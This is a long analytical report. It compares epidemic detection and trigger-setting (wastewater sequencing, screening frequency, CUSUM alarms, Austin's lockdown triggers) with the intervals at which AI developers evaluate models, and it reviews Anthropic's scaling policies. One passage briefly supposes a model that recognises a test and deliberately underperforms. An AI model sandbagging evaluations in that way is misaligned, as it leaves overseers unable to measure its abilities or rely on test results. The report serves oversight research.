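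Liu and colleagues simulated whether better surveillance would have detected COVID-19 sooner in Wuhan. They estimated that routine hospital tests for whole families of viruses would have detected it at about 2,300 cases, compared with 3,400 in reality, a gain of 0.6 doublings, or three days. That is less than the model's average error of about a week in predicting when US states would find their first cases. In a slow epidemic, a modest gain in doublings can save much more time, and they estimated that hospital monitoring would detect HIV 110 weeks earlier.

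### Finding a virus in sewage

Wastewater contains genetic material from everyone in an area, including infected people who never see a doctor. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of whatever genetic material a sample contains, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for. However, viruses that infect humans are very rare in wastewater samples. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from four earlier studies and found that these viruses typically made up 2.5 to 18 of every million fragments, or "reads".

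They combined the sequencing data with local infection estimates for 11 viruses. This gave them a, the share of reads that would come from a virus in a week when 1% of the population caught it. They counted a virus as detected after 100 reads in total. Their results closely follow the rule

n = 100 / (a × c)

where n is the number of reads needed each week to detect the virus by the time c percent of people have caught it.

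The table gives their results for a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, at a single site. The three rows use data from studies led by Crits-Christoph, Rothman and Spurbeck.

| Data | Weekly reads to detect at 1% infected | Yearly cost at 1% | Yearly cost at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crits-Christoph | 430 million | $144,000 | $1.98 million |
| Rothman | 1.7 billion | $271,000 | $7.87 million |
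| Spurbeck | 260 billion | $11.8 million | over $1 billion |

With ten times as many reads, a system can detect the virus when a tenth as many people have caught it. The epidemic reaches that lower level about 3.3 doublings earlier (log2(10)), which is ten days at a T of three days. The next tenfold increase gains only another ten days, so moving from the 1% column to the 0.01% column takes a hundred times the reads and gains 20 days. Extra attempts at a task that a model rarely completes have similarly diminishing returns.

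The differences between the rows are larger than the gain from most budgets. The virus's share of reads varied about 630-fold between studies, even after Grimm and colleagues allowed for local infection rates. That is 9.3 doublings, so with the same number of reads, one set-up could detect an epidemic four weeks before another. Grimm and colleagues think the sewers and the laboratory methods both contribute. Better elicitation also made a large difference, 5.5 doublings, in Project Naptime's tests of GPT-4 Turbo.

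A laboratory can add probes that pick out the genetic material of known viruses. This cut the yearly cost of detection at 0.01% infected from $7.87 million to $287,000 with Rothman's data and from $1.98 million to $69,100 with Crits-Christoph's. But the probes cover only about 40 respiratory viruses, and they may make others harder to find. The estimated share of reads from one type of norovirus, which the probes don't target, fell fivefold in one study and rose 25-fold in the other. Likewise, a better test of an AI's virology knowledge gives no earlier warning of a dangerous skill that nobody has listed.

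Surveillance at this depth now exists in parts of the United States. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 27 sites in nine states that covers 13 million people, with about a billion pairs of reads per sample. If each pair counts as one read, a weekly sample of that size would detect a COVID-like virus when about 0.4% of people are infected, using Crits-Christoph's figure for the virus's share of reads, or 1.7% using Rothman's. In an area of 500,000 people, that is about 2,000 to 8,000 infections. A virus that starts elsewhere would first have to reach one of the sites.

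### Frequent tests and sensitive tests

When money is limited, a tester may have to choose between a sensitive test used rarely and a cruder one used often. Larremore, Wilder and colleagues compared the two in *Test sensitivity is secondary to frequency and turnaround time for COVID-19 screening* (2021) by simulating the amount of virus in 10,000 infected people. The sensitive test, like a laboratory PCR test, could detect as few as 1,000 copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre. The cruder one, like a rapid home test, needed 100,000. In the model, people were infectious only above a million copies, so either test could detect anyone who was infectious when tested.

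With either test, weekly testing removed 62% to 66% of total infectiousness, and testing every two weeks removed 45% to 47%. These figures include the effect of some people isolating because of symptoms. Making the test a hundred times as sensitive therefore added at most a few percentage points, while testing twice as often added at least 15. In a simulated campus of 20,000 people, weekly testing with either test held back outbreaks, but testing every two weeks did not.

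Sensitivity matters so little because the virus grows so fast. The two detection limits are 6.6 doublings apart, but the virus probably grows that much in about a day. The more sensitive test therefore detects an infection about a day earlier, whereas someone who has just missed a weekly test waits seven days for the next one.

A slow result can cancel that head start. In one example, a person tests positive six days after exposure. If the result is immediate, isolation prevents 65% of the person's infectiousness. If the result takes two days, 34% of the infectiousness occurs during the wait and isolation prevents only 31%. Larremore and colleagues put the usual time for a PCR result at one to two days. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* reports a similar effect for whole populations. It models a government that adjusts restrictions to the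 latest case counts, and cutting the delay in those counts from 14 days to two reduced total cases by 80%.

A test's sensitivity matters more when testing is less frequent. *Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 Screening Strategies to Permit the Safe Reopening* modelled a college of 5,000 students over an 80-day semester. Raising sensitivity from 70% to 90% cut infections from 162 to 149 with daily testing, but from 1,840 to 1,118 with weekly testing. Testing every three days at 70% sensitivity resulted in 379 infections, about a third as many as weekly testing at 90%. The less sensitive tests are also much cheaper, with one PCR test costing as much as about 66 rapid tests at the prices in *Modeling the effectiveness of RT-PCR, RT-LAMP, and antigen testing strategies*.

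### Quick tests for AI models

An AI developer faces a similar choice between a quick automated test of each new model version and a thorough evaluation with expert elicitation. Suppose the thorough evaluation happens every six months, takes a month and measures ability correctly. The quick test runs every month and gives immediate results, but underestimates the model's ability by a fixed number of doublings. The table shows the longest possible delay between a model reaching the alert threshold and the developer learning of it.

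| T (months) | Thorough evaluation | Quick test, 0.5 doublings too low | Quick test, 1.8 doublings too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 months | 5 months | 15.4 months |
| 4.7 | 7 months | 3.4 months | 9.5 months |
| 2 | 7 months | 2 months | 4.6 months |

The last column uses the gain that Lyptus Research found when it gave GPT-5.3 Codex a larger token budget. With an error that large, the quick test is worse at the two slower growth rates and better only when T is two months, so the case for quick tests gets stronger as growth speeds up. The COVID-19 result doesn't carry over directly, because a virus grows enough in a day to make up for a crude test's lower sensitivity, while an AI model may need most of a year.

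A developer who knows the size of the error can remove the extra delay by lowering the quick test's alert threshold by the same number of doublings. To measure the error, the developer has to evaluate the same model thoroughly, and has to repeat this for later models because newer ones gain more from larger token budgets.

The comparison with screening is weakest when the same fault causes every miss. A person who tests negative early in an infection will usually have far more virus by the next test, but a model that fails because the testers gave it the wrong tools will fail again next month unless they change them. A model that recognises the test and deliberately underperforms will also fail again.

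Suppose a test misses a dangerous skill 30% of the time. If the misses are independent, four tests will all miss it less than 1% of the time. But if a persistent fault hides the skill in 20% of models, and the other misses are due to chance, the chance that every test misses it stays at about 20% however often the developer repeats the test. Changing the tools, prompts or testers between rounds lowers that chance more than adding rounds does.

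Screening can also succeed while missing many infections, because an epidemic shrinks once each case infects fewer than one other person on average. A developer cannot safely miss even one dangerous model if a single one can cause severe harm. Frequent cheap tests are therefore useful for noticing growth early, but a run of low scores on them is weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Small excesses and false alarms

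An outbreak also has to stand out from ordinary illness. COVID-19 reached the United States during the influenza season, and according to *Public Health Response to the Initiation and Spread of Pandemic COVID-19*, none of the systems that tracked respiratory illness showed anything unusual at first. At four urgent care centres in Santa Clara County, California, about 8% of patients with respiratory symptoms in early March had the new virus.

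Such a share is hard to notice. Suppose a clinic expects 100 respiratory patients a day, with a standard deviation of ten. If the new virus accounts for 8% of patients, the clinic sees about nine extra, which is less than one standard deviation. A simple alarm set at three standard deviations would go off at 30 extra patients, 1.7 doublings later.

A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects small increases sooner by adding them up. Each day, the method takes the new count, x, subtracts an allowance, k, set a little above the expected count, and adds the difference to a running total, S:

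S today = max(0, S yesterday + x − k)

The total can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't hide a later rise. For the clinic, k is 105 and the alarm sounds when S reaches 50. The table ignores random variation and assumes that the extra patients double every three days.

| Day | Extra patients | Running total, S |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 14 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 33 |
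| 5 | 23 | 50 |
| 6 | 29 | 74 |
| 7 | 36 | 105 |

The CUSUM raises an alarm on day 5 and the simple rule on day 7. If the counts otherwise varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, either rule would raise a false alarm roughly once every two or three years. The CUSUM's advantage is greater when growth is slow. If there were always nine extra patients a day, the CUSUM would take about 13 days to raise an alarm, and the simple rule would take more than six weeks on average.

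Records of real outbreaks show how much a low false-alarm rate delays detection. *Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus* (Watkins, Eagleson and colleagues, 2008) tested several detection methods on 14 years of daily case reports from Western Australia, in which two epidemiologists had identified 15 outbreaks. The table compares the most successful CUSUM with C1, a simpler rule that compares each day with the previous week.

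| Method | False alarms | Outbreaks detected | Detected in first week | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | about one in 6 months | 15 | 9 | 5 days |
| CUSUM | about one in 3 years | 14 | 3 | 16.5 days |
| C1 | about one in 6 months | 8 | 2 | 18.5 days |
| C1 | about one in 3 years | 4 | 2 | 36.5 days |

The medians leave out the outbreaks that each method missed, which makes C1 look better than it is. Reducing false alarms from two a year to one every three years made the CUSUM detect outbreaks 11.5 days later. In a similar comparison, *Disease surveillance using a hidden Markov model* found that the chosen false-alarm rate affected performance more than the size of the outbreak did.

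Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for confirmation. *A Bayesian spatio‐temporal approach for real‐time detection of disease outbreaks* tested a rule that raises an alarm only after several suspicious days in a row. With daily counts and a T of three days, the outbreak grows by a third of a doubling during each extra day of waiting. If an AI developer tests every six months and waits for the next round to confirm a result, the skill grows by 1.3 doublings in the meantime at a T of 4.7 months, and by three at a T of two months. Repeating the evaluation at once with new tasks would leave much less time for growth.

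A CUSUM could in principle detect a series of minor gains like the one OpenAI described in biology, but developers release far fewer models than clinics see patients. Suppose releases come every three months and each normally adds half a doubling, but growth speeds up to 0.8 doublings per release. If the CUSUM subtracts an allowance of 0.6 from each release's growth and raises an alarm when the running total passes 0.5, the alarm comes at the third release. By then the skill has grown by 2.4 doublings, more than half of a four-doubling buffer. The same alarm would go off with no change in growth if one measurement were too high by two-thirds of a doubling, which is within the usual error of METR's time horizons.

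### How late countries detected COVID-19

Davis, Chinazzi and colleagues modelled travel and infection across about 200 countries and territories to reconstruct the early spread of SARS-CoV-2 (*Cryptic transmission of SARS-CoV-2 and the first COVID-19 wave*, 2021). They estimated that by 8 March 2020, surveillance had detected 9 in every 1,000 infections in the United States (90% interval 1 to 35) and 35 in every 1,000 in Europe.

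The official count was 6.8 doublings behind the true number of infections in the United States and 4.8 doublings behind in Europe. Davis and colleagues treat a doubling as taking three to five days. At that rate, true infections had passed the official count 20 to 34 days earlier in the United States and about 15 to 24 days earlier in Europe.

They dated the start of local spread to the first day with at least ten new local infections. Their median estimates put this in the week of 19 January for California and near the end of January for Italy, the UK, Germany and France. Italy closed off its first towns on 23 February, more than three weeks after its estimated start. In that time, infections could have doubled five to eight times, growing roughly 30-fold to 250-fold.

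These dates come from a model, but stored patient samples support the general picture. *Molecular evidence of SARS-CoV-2 in New York before the first pandemic wave* found the virus in New York City at least six to eight weeks before cases surged there. The researchers couldn't reconstruct full genomes from the samples, so they couldn't tell whether those early infections started the later wave.

Much of the delay came from the rules about whom to test. In the first weeks, most countries tested only people with symptoms and a travel history linked to China, although the virus was already spreading locally and arriving from elsewhere. A more sensitive test would still have missed infected people who didn't qualify for testing. When Davis and colleagues simulated testing that ignored travel history, the epidemic progressed considerably more slowly. By the same arithmetic as for wastewater, if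 testing had detected ten times as large a share of infections, the official count would have reached any given number 3.3 doublings earlier, or 10 to 17 days.

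## Epidemic trigger levels and statistical signs of a coming outbreak

Once surveillance has detected an epidemic, officials must decide what level should trigger restrictions. If they act too early, people lose income and schooling for little benefit, but if they wait too long, hospitals run out of beds. Officials in Austin, Texas, faced this choice in spring 2020, and the modellers who advised them published their method.

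### Setting a trigger back from hospital capacity

A trigger is a measured level at which officials have agreed to act. *Timing social distancing to avert unmanageable COVID-19 hospital surges* (Duque, Morton and colleagues, 2020) based its trigger on the seven-day average of new COVID-19 hospital admissions in the Austin area, which has about 2.2 million people. Confirmed cases rose and fell with the supply of tests, and deaths came later than admissions.

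The trigger has to be well below what the hospitals can handle, because many of the people who will soon need a bed already carry the virus when a lockdown begins. If admissions double every T days and keep growing for G days after they cross the trigger, they grow by a factor of 2^(G/T). Hospitals with K beds and an average stay of D days can admit K/D patients a day. The highest safe trigger, A, is therefore roughly

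A = (K/D) / 2^(G/T)

Austin had about 3,240 beds for COVID-19 patients. Suppose, for illustration, that patients stay ten days, so the hospitals can admit 324 patients a day. Suppose also that G is 14 days: ten days from infection to admission, three because a seven-day average trails the latest count, and one to issue the order.

| T (days) | Growth during the lag | Highest safe trigger (admissions a day) |
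|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2-fold | 162 |
| 7 | 4-fold | 81 |
| 3.5 | 16-fold | 20 |

The growth during the lag is the safety buffer from the earlier calculations, with days in place of months.

Duque and colleagues used 300 simulations of the epidemic, instead of a formula, to search for the triggers that gave the fewest expected days of lockdown while keeping the chance of running out of beds at or below 1%. They found triggers of 80 admissions a day until the end of September 2020 and 215 after that, when, based on the model, they expected enough immunity for a new wave to subside without another lockdown. The match between 80 and the table's 81 is partly luck, since the table uses round numbers.

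With these triggers, the expected time in lockdown in the model was 135 days. A cautious guess of 50 admissions as the trigger would have added more than 150 days. The triggers also depended on how well people at high risk could shelter. If sheltering cut their risk by 80% instead of 95%, the first trigger fell to 30 and the lockdowns lasted 346 days on average.

Duque and colleagues designed the triggers to protect hospital capacity, not to minimise deaths. They expected 2,929 deaths by September 2021 with the triggers, compared with 81 under a continuous lockdown. They also assumed that people respond to an order immediately, and a delay would require a lower trigger.

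### Austin's triggers in use

Austin adopted a staged version of this system in May 2020. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) compared it with four alternatives by simulating the year from October 2020. The simulations assumed the area had 331 intensive care (ICU) beds for COVID-19 patients.

| Policy | Trigger for the strictest stage | Chance of exceeding ICU capacity | Median days in the strictest stage |
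|---|---|---|---|
| Four stages, designed around ICU beds | 120 admissions a day | 2.7% | 14 |
| Two stages, designed around ICU beds | 90 admissions a day | 1.7% | 65 |
| Four stages, designed around all beds | 200 admissions a day | 20% | 0 |
| Based on France's system | 60% of ICU beds full | 38% | 39 |
| Based on Harvard's criteria | 25 new cases a day per 100,000 people | 0% | 42 |

The French-style policy had the highest chance of overwhelming the hospitals and still needed almost three times as many days of lockdown as the best policy. When 60% of the beds are full, only 0.7 more doublings will fill the rest. If the number of ICU patients doubles every 14 days, that takes ten days, and the beds run out before a lockdown has had much effect. The policy designed around all beds failed because the ICU beds ran out first, so a trigger has to protect whichever resource will run out soonest.

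The two-stage policy, which had no restrictions between its mild and strictest stages, was in the strictest stage more than four times as long as the four-stage policy. Milder measures taken earlier can therefore replace much of a lockdown.

In October 2020, Austin's hospitals cut their estimate of ICU capacity from 331 beds to 200 because they had more patients with other illnesses and too few staff. The lower capacity removed 0.7 doublings of buffer, and the modellers recommended lower triggers for the two strictest stages. The city delayed announcing the change until admissions began to rise, to avoid undermining public trust. It moved to the strictest stage on 23 December, and the number of ICU patients peaked 20 days later at just under 200.

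By March 2021, the county that includes Austin had reported 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 161 for all of Texas. The age, health or behaviour of the county's residents may explain some of that difference, so the difference is weaker evidence for the triggers than the timing of the ICU peak.

### The cost of acting a week late

If an epidemic doubles every T days and the same measures start d days earlier, the later case counts shrink by a factor of 2^(d/T). The share of cases avoided is

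1 − 2^(−d/T)

Pei, Kandula and Shaman estimated this share for the United States by simulating the spring of 2020 with the same control measures starting one or two weeks earlier. According to their final figures, reported in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, starting one week earlier would have prevented 32,335 deaths by 3 May (49% of the total), and starting two weeks earlier 59,351 (91%).

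*Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* did the same for England, and Washington University School of Medicine modelled a later start in St. Louis. The table's last column gives the doubling time at which the simple formula produces each result.

| Place | Change in timing | Modelled effect | Implied T (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 week earlier | 53% fewer cases | 6.4 |
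| United States | 2 weeks earlier | 91% fewer cases | 4.0 |
| New York area | 1 week earlier | 73% fewer cases | 3.7 |
| New York area | 2 weeks earlier | 97% fewer cases | 2.8 |
| England | 1 week earlier | 74% fewer cases | 3.6 |
| England | 2 weeks earlier | 93% fewer cases | 3.6 |
| St. Louis | 2 weeks later | 8.7 times the hospitalisations | 4.5 |

The two English results fit a single doubling time, with each week of delay multiplying cases by almost four. No single doubling time fits the American results, so the simple formula only approximates that model.

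These models all assume that people would have followed the rules equally well on a different date. In early March 2020, few Americans knew anyone who had died of COVID-19, and many might have ignored an order to stay at home. The American totals also stop on 3 May, so some of the "avoided" cases might only have been delayed. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health reviewed an early version in *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* and objected that the model treats all control measures as one package. The model therefore can't show which measure to bring forward. The school added that the results apply mainly to densely populated cities.

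Other studies found smaller effects. In *Evaluating the impact of stay-at-home orders*, the timing of the orders had only a modest overall effect on when cases and deaths peaked, though the effect was stronger in regions that acted late. *Estimating time-dependent contact*, a model of the island of Ireland, found no clear benefit from starting the second lockdown a week earlier there, where people had already been reducing their contacts. This fits the formula, in which delay has little effect when growth is slow.

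### Why people expect straight lines

Officials who wait until the numbers look alarming may wait too long, because people tend to underestimate exponential growth. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online experiments with Americans in March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their average estimates rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth by 45.7%.

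In another experiment, all participants learned the current number of cases and that it was doubling every three days. At that rate, cases grow 32-fold in 15 days. Participants who estimated the total in five three-day steps gave final figures 2.7 times as high as those who estimated it directly. They also supported social distancing more. The experiment measured opinions, not behaviour, but it suggests that working through a forecast one doubling at a time is an easy way to reduce underestimates of growth.

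An AI developer who made the same mistake would overestimate how much time was left. Suppose the time horizon grows from one hour to two in 4.7 months. If it then gained an hour every 4.7 months, it would take another 66 months to reach 16 hours, but only 14 months if it kept doubling. A trigger agreed in advance helps because nobody has to judge the curve while it is rising.

### Slow recovery as a warning

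The triggers described so far respond to growth that has already begun. Some researchers hope to detect a coming outbreak before then by looking for critical slowing down. *The potential of resilience indicators to anticipate infectious disease outbreaks* (Delecroix, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) explains that a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small shocks. For a disease, the tipping point comes when R, the average number of people each case infects under current conditions, reaches 1. Below 1, an imported infection sets off a chain of cases that dies out, but the chain lasts longer the closer R is to 1.

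A simple model shows what this does to the case counts. Suppose one infected traveller arrives, on average, in each round of transmission, and that arrivals and new infections vary by chance according to a Poisson distribution. If R stays constant below 1, the average number of cases per round is

m = 1/(1 − R)

and the variance, which measures how widely the counts scatter around that average, is m/(1 − R²). The autocorrelation, or how closely each count resembles the one before, equals R.

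| R | Average cases per round | Variance | Autocorrelation | Rounds for a surplus of cases to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 14 | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 53 | 0.9 | 6.6 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 205 | 0.95 | 13.5 |

The variance rises 77-fold from the first row to the last, even though a sustained outbreak is impossible in every row. An analyst who sees variance and autocorrelation rise together can suspect that R is approaching 1, even without knowing what is driving the change.

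Brett and Rohani (2020), in *Dynamical footprints enable detection of disease emergence*, used this idea to build an alarm. They simulated 10,000 histories of case reports, half with R rising to 1 and half with no trend, and trained an algorithm to tell them apart using eight statistics. Applied to real diseases without retraining, the algorithm raised an alarm about four years before England's 2004–05 mumps outbreak and about 30 days before the main outbreak of plague in Madagascar in 2017. For two types of dengue in Puerto Rico, it gave warnings 18 months and about six months ahead.

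The algorithm estimates whether R is nearing 1, not when an outbreak will come or how large it will be. In a test on whooping cough in the United States, it flagged nearly all the states where the disease was returning, but also raised false alarms in 30% to 50% of the others. Brett and Rohani warn that users could grow tired of false alarms, and that a stricter setting would give less warning. The method can't predict sudden outbreaks, such as one caused by a virus that already spreads easily between people when it jumps from animals.

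### When the signals failed

Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues (2022), in *Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave*, calculated ten indicators for 27 European countries as R climbed back above 1. Most indicators tended to fall when in theory they should have risen, and no country had a statistically significant rise in more than three.

The theory assumes that a system has settled and that conditions then change slowly. In Europe, cases from the first wave were still declining when R began to rise again, and R took a median of only 42 days to go from its lowest point to its next peak. The decline in cases also lowered the variance and autocorrelation. In simulations, most indicators worked well when R stayed at 0.5 for 200 days between the waves. When it stayed there for only 25 days and then rose quickly, the usual statistical test almost never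 detected the coming wave. A fall in the indicators couldn't serve as an alarm either, because they also fell when no second wave followed.

Other results are mixed. *Early warning signal reliability varies with COVID-19 waves* (O'Brien and Clements, 2021) found that a combination of variance, autocorrelation and skewness (how lopsided the counts are) could predict rises in cases in 24 countries, but worked better for some waves than for others. Delecroix and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of these indicators and found that the share of outbreaks detected ranged from 3% to 100%, with warnings coming between ten days and 68 months ahead. More than half of the studies used only simulated data.

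In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012), the ecologists Boettiger and Hastings had already measured how often such signals mislead. They studied water fleas in a laboratory tank, an Antarctic ice-core record and a simulated animal population. For each, they simulated 500 histories of a stable system and 500 of one approaching a tipping point. They compared two ways of detecting the approach. One looks for rising variance, and the other, more demanding method fits a model of each situation and checks which explains the data better. The table gives the share of approaching tipping points that each method detected when it raised a false alarm in 5% of stable systems.

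| Data | Observations | Rising variance | Model comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% |
| Water fleas | 16 | 5.0% | 34% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% |

For the water fleas and the ice core, rising variance did no better than chance. Even the 25% detection rate would make a poor alarm if tipping points are rare. If one system in 20 is approaching a tipping point, only about a fifth of the alarms will be correct.

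Testing these methods only on past disasters can make them look better than they are. In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings simulated populations under constant conditions, so any collapse happened by chance. Of the 266 populations they selected because they had collapsed, many showed rising variance and autocorrelation beforehand, although nothing had been pushing them towards a tipping point. A researcher who studied only collapsed systems would count these as successful warnings. Researchers could make the same error with AI precursors if they look back only at skills that appeared and ignore precursors that led to nothing.

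### What carries over to AI

Delay has the same arithmetic for AI skills as for epidemics, but the urgency depends on the doubling time, T. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* notes that an epidemic as fast as early COVID-19 leaves effectively no time to learn about the disease before deciding. At a T of three days, infections grow about a thousandfold in a month. A hacking skill grows by 16% in a month if T is 4.7 months, and by 41% if T is two months. An AI developer therefore usually has time to repeat a doubtful test, although several delays add up.

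The method of working backward from capacity to set a trigger also applies to AI, most directly where people can count the capacity. Suppose software companies can repair 1,000 AI-discovered security flaws a month and need six months to expand their teams. If monthly discoveries double every 4.7 months, the companies should start expanding when discoveries reach about 410 a month. If they double every two months, the companies should start at 125. As in Austin, the companies would have to lower the trigger if staff left or other work took up their time.

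The danger threshold for a model's skill is much harder to set than one based on a count of Austin's hospital beds, because nobody can measure how much hacking ability a society can withstand. There is also no agreed unit for the ability. Time horizons are a less stable measure than hospital admissions because they can change with the test tasks, as GPT-5's did.

Growth in AI skills is also less predictable than growth in infections. Infections multiply because infected people infect others, so epidemiologists can estimate how fewer contacts or more immunity will change T. AI skills grow through investment, new methods and more computing, and researchers know of no comparable mechanism from which to estimate how long a doubling trend will last. A lockdown slows the epidemic itself, and officials can lift it when admissions fall, but safeguards on a model usually leave its skill intact, and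 the next model will probably be more capable.

Critical slowing down is the least useful part of the comparison. It needs a long series of frequent counts, and companies release too few models to supply one. With 12 releases, an autocorrelation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.25, too large to reliably distinguish it from 0.8. Even with more releases, the method would fit poorly because it measures how fast a system returns to its normal state after a shock, and a model's hacking skill has no normal state to return to. A wider scatter in test scores could therefore simply mean that the developers had tried different training methods.

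## Testing intervals and safety buffers in company frameworks and law

Some AI companies have written policies about when to test a model and how to respond to the results, much as Austin's officials set in advance the number of hospital admissions that would trigger a lockdown. Sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul in 2024 to test their models for severe risks, and METR counted three that had already published detailed policies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each policy originally gave a number for how much a model could grow between tests, but the three companies have since dropped those numbers.

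### Anthropic's rule of four and six

Under Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), staff would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even mid-training, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer so that training could safely continue while the tests ran.

Converting these ratios into months requires a growth rate. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the example of computing and algorithmic efficiency each growing threefold a year, which makes effective compute grow ninefold. At that rate, fourfold growth takes 7.6 months and sixfold growth takes 9.8 months. In the worst case, a model crosses the alert threshold just after a test and grows almost fourfold before the next one. It then needs to grow only another 1.5-fold to reach the danger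 threshold, which takes 2.2 months.

If growth were that smooth, the three-month rule would trigger a test first and leave 6.8 months. But the same growth happens much faster within a single training run. Suppose a new model will use 12 times the effective compute of the last one, accumulated evenly over a 90-day run. If the last model was just below the alert threshold, the new one reaches the fourfold test on day 30 and the danger threshold on day 45, which gives testers 15 days. If they need a month and training continues, the model passes the danger threshold before they finish.

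Anthropic planned to pause training if a test reached the alert threshold before the stronger protections were ready, and then to study how dangerous the model was. If the model was close to the danger threshold, training would resume only once the protections for storing it securely were in place. If it had already passed that threshold, the company would lock down the weights immediately and consider deleting them.

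A pause stops the model from improving while people build the safeguards, so the buffer has to cover only the wait for a test and the test itself. With ninefold growth a year, a 7.6-month wait and one month of testing, the developer has 1.2 months to spare. Without a pause, six months of work on safeguards would finish almost five months after the buffer ran out.

The policy also suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute. The model could then grow threefold after the test before using up the same sixfold buffer. That growth takes six months at the illustrative rate, compared with 2.2 months under the fourfold rule. In the 90-day training run, testers would have 30 days instead of 15.

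### What the company learned in a year

In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The delay was harmless, since a skill that doubles every 4.7 months grows by about 1.5% in three days. The company said the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

The same review described more serious problems. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one risk area, staff hadn't designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic explained that it couldn't confidently predict the size of a buffer with existing techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It considered the risk minimal as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly with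 scale, but warned that it might need numerical predictions later.

Nobody had therefore shown that the tests met the sixfold target. If the real buffer in that area was threefold, a model could have gone from the alert level to the dangerous level between two tests spaced a fourfold increase apart.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger but no longer gave a number for the safety buffer. Staff would first run a quick preliminary assessment. They would run a full one if effective compute had grown fourfold since the last full assessment, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated. The company would ideally finish testing and reach a decision within about a month.

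At ninefold growth a year, a model grows threefold in six months and 3.6-fold in seven. If the old sixfold buffer still applied, 2.8 months would remain after a decision at seven months. Under the policy, the company could also limit further training of a model just below a threshold to less than the usual fourfold increase until the protections were ready.

Anthropic later added that the three-month schedule had pushed teams to test often rather than test thoroughly and improve their methods. Moving from three months to six lengthens the wait by up to three months, or 3/T doublings if ability doubles every T months. The change is worthwhile only if better elicitation reveals at least that many doublings of ability that a rushed test would have missed.

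| T (months) | Doublings that better elicitation must reveal | Same amount as a ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 4.7 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.8 |

Lyptus Research gained 1.8 doublings from a larger token budget, which would have justified the extra wait in every row. A smaller gain from better prompting would justify it only when growth is slow. The longer interval was therefore easier to defend in 2024 than it would be with a doubling time of two months.

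### From testing dates to reporting dates

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy again. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has no fixed interval between tests. Instead, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, with test results for the models it covers and an argument about whether the benefits justify the risks. The first report came out in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August.

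A testing interval limits how long a dangerous skill can go unnoticed inside a company. Outsiders may wait longer for information, up to the length of the reporting interval, since a company could test every week and report twice a year. It could also publish reports on time but base them on old tests, although Anthropic limits this by requiring each report to describe its models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication.

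Suppose Anthropic starts using a model internally one day after that date. The report that comes out a month later doesn't cover the model, and the next report can come six months after that, so outsiders might wait seven months to read about it. In that time, a skill doubles 1.5 times if the doubling time T is 4.7 months, and 3.5 times if T is two months.

Two exceptions shorten the wait for the most capable models. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. It must also do so within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks, either from high-stakes misalignment or from automating research. But the policy sets no deadline for making that determination.

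Anthropic also changed what follows an alert. Its 2023 policy committed it to pausing regardless of what competitors did. The 2026 version commits it to delaying highly capable models only in particular circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its competitors have strong safety measures, though it may still pause at other times. Anthropic's reasoning is that a careful developer who stops alone may let developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Since a pause is no longer guaranteed, a cautious estimate of warning time has to subtract the time needed to build safeguards, as in the example that finished almost five months late.

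The new policy does include a threshold for faster growth, which is met if Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to advance at twice the earlier rate, with automated research as a plausible major cause. At that rate, one year brings two ordinary years of progress, so ninefold annual growth becomes 81-fold.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of 10 November 2026 in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Under a policy of testing only finished models, Anthropic would have had to wait for a later model, so on this point the 2026 policy gives earlier warning than its predecessors.

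### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

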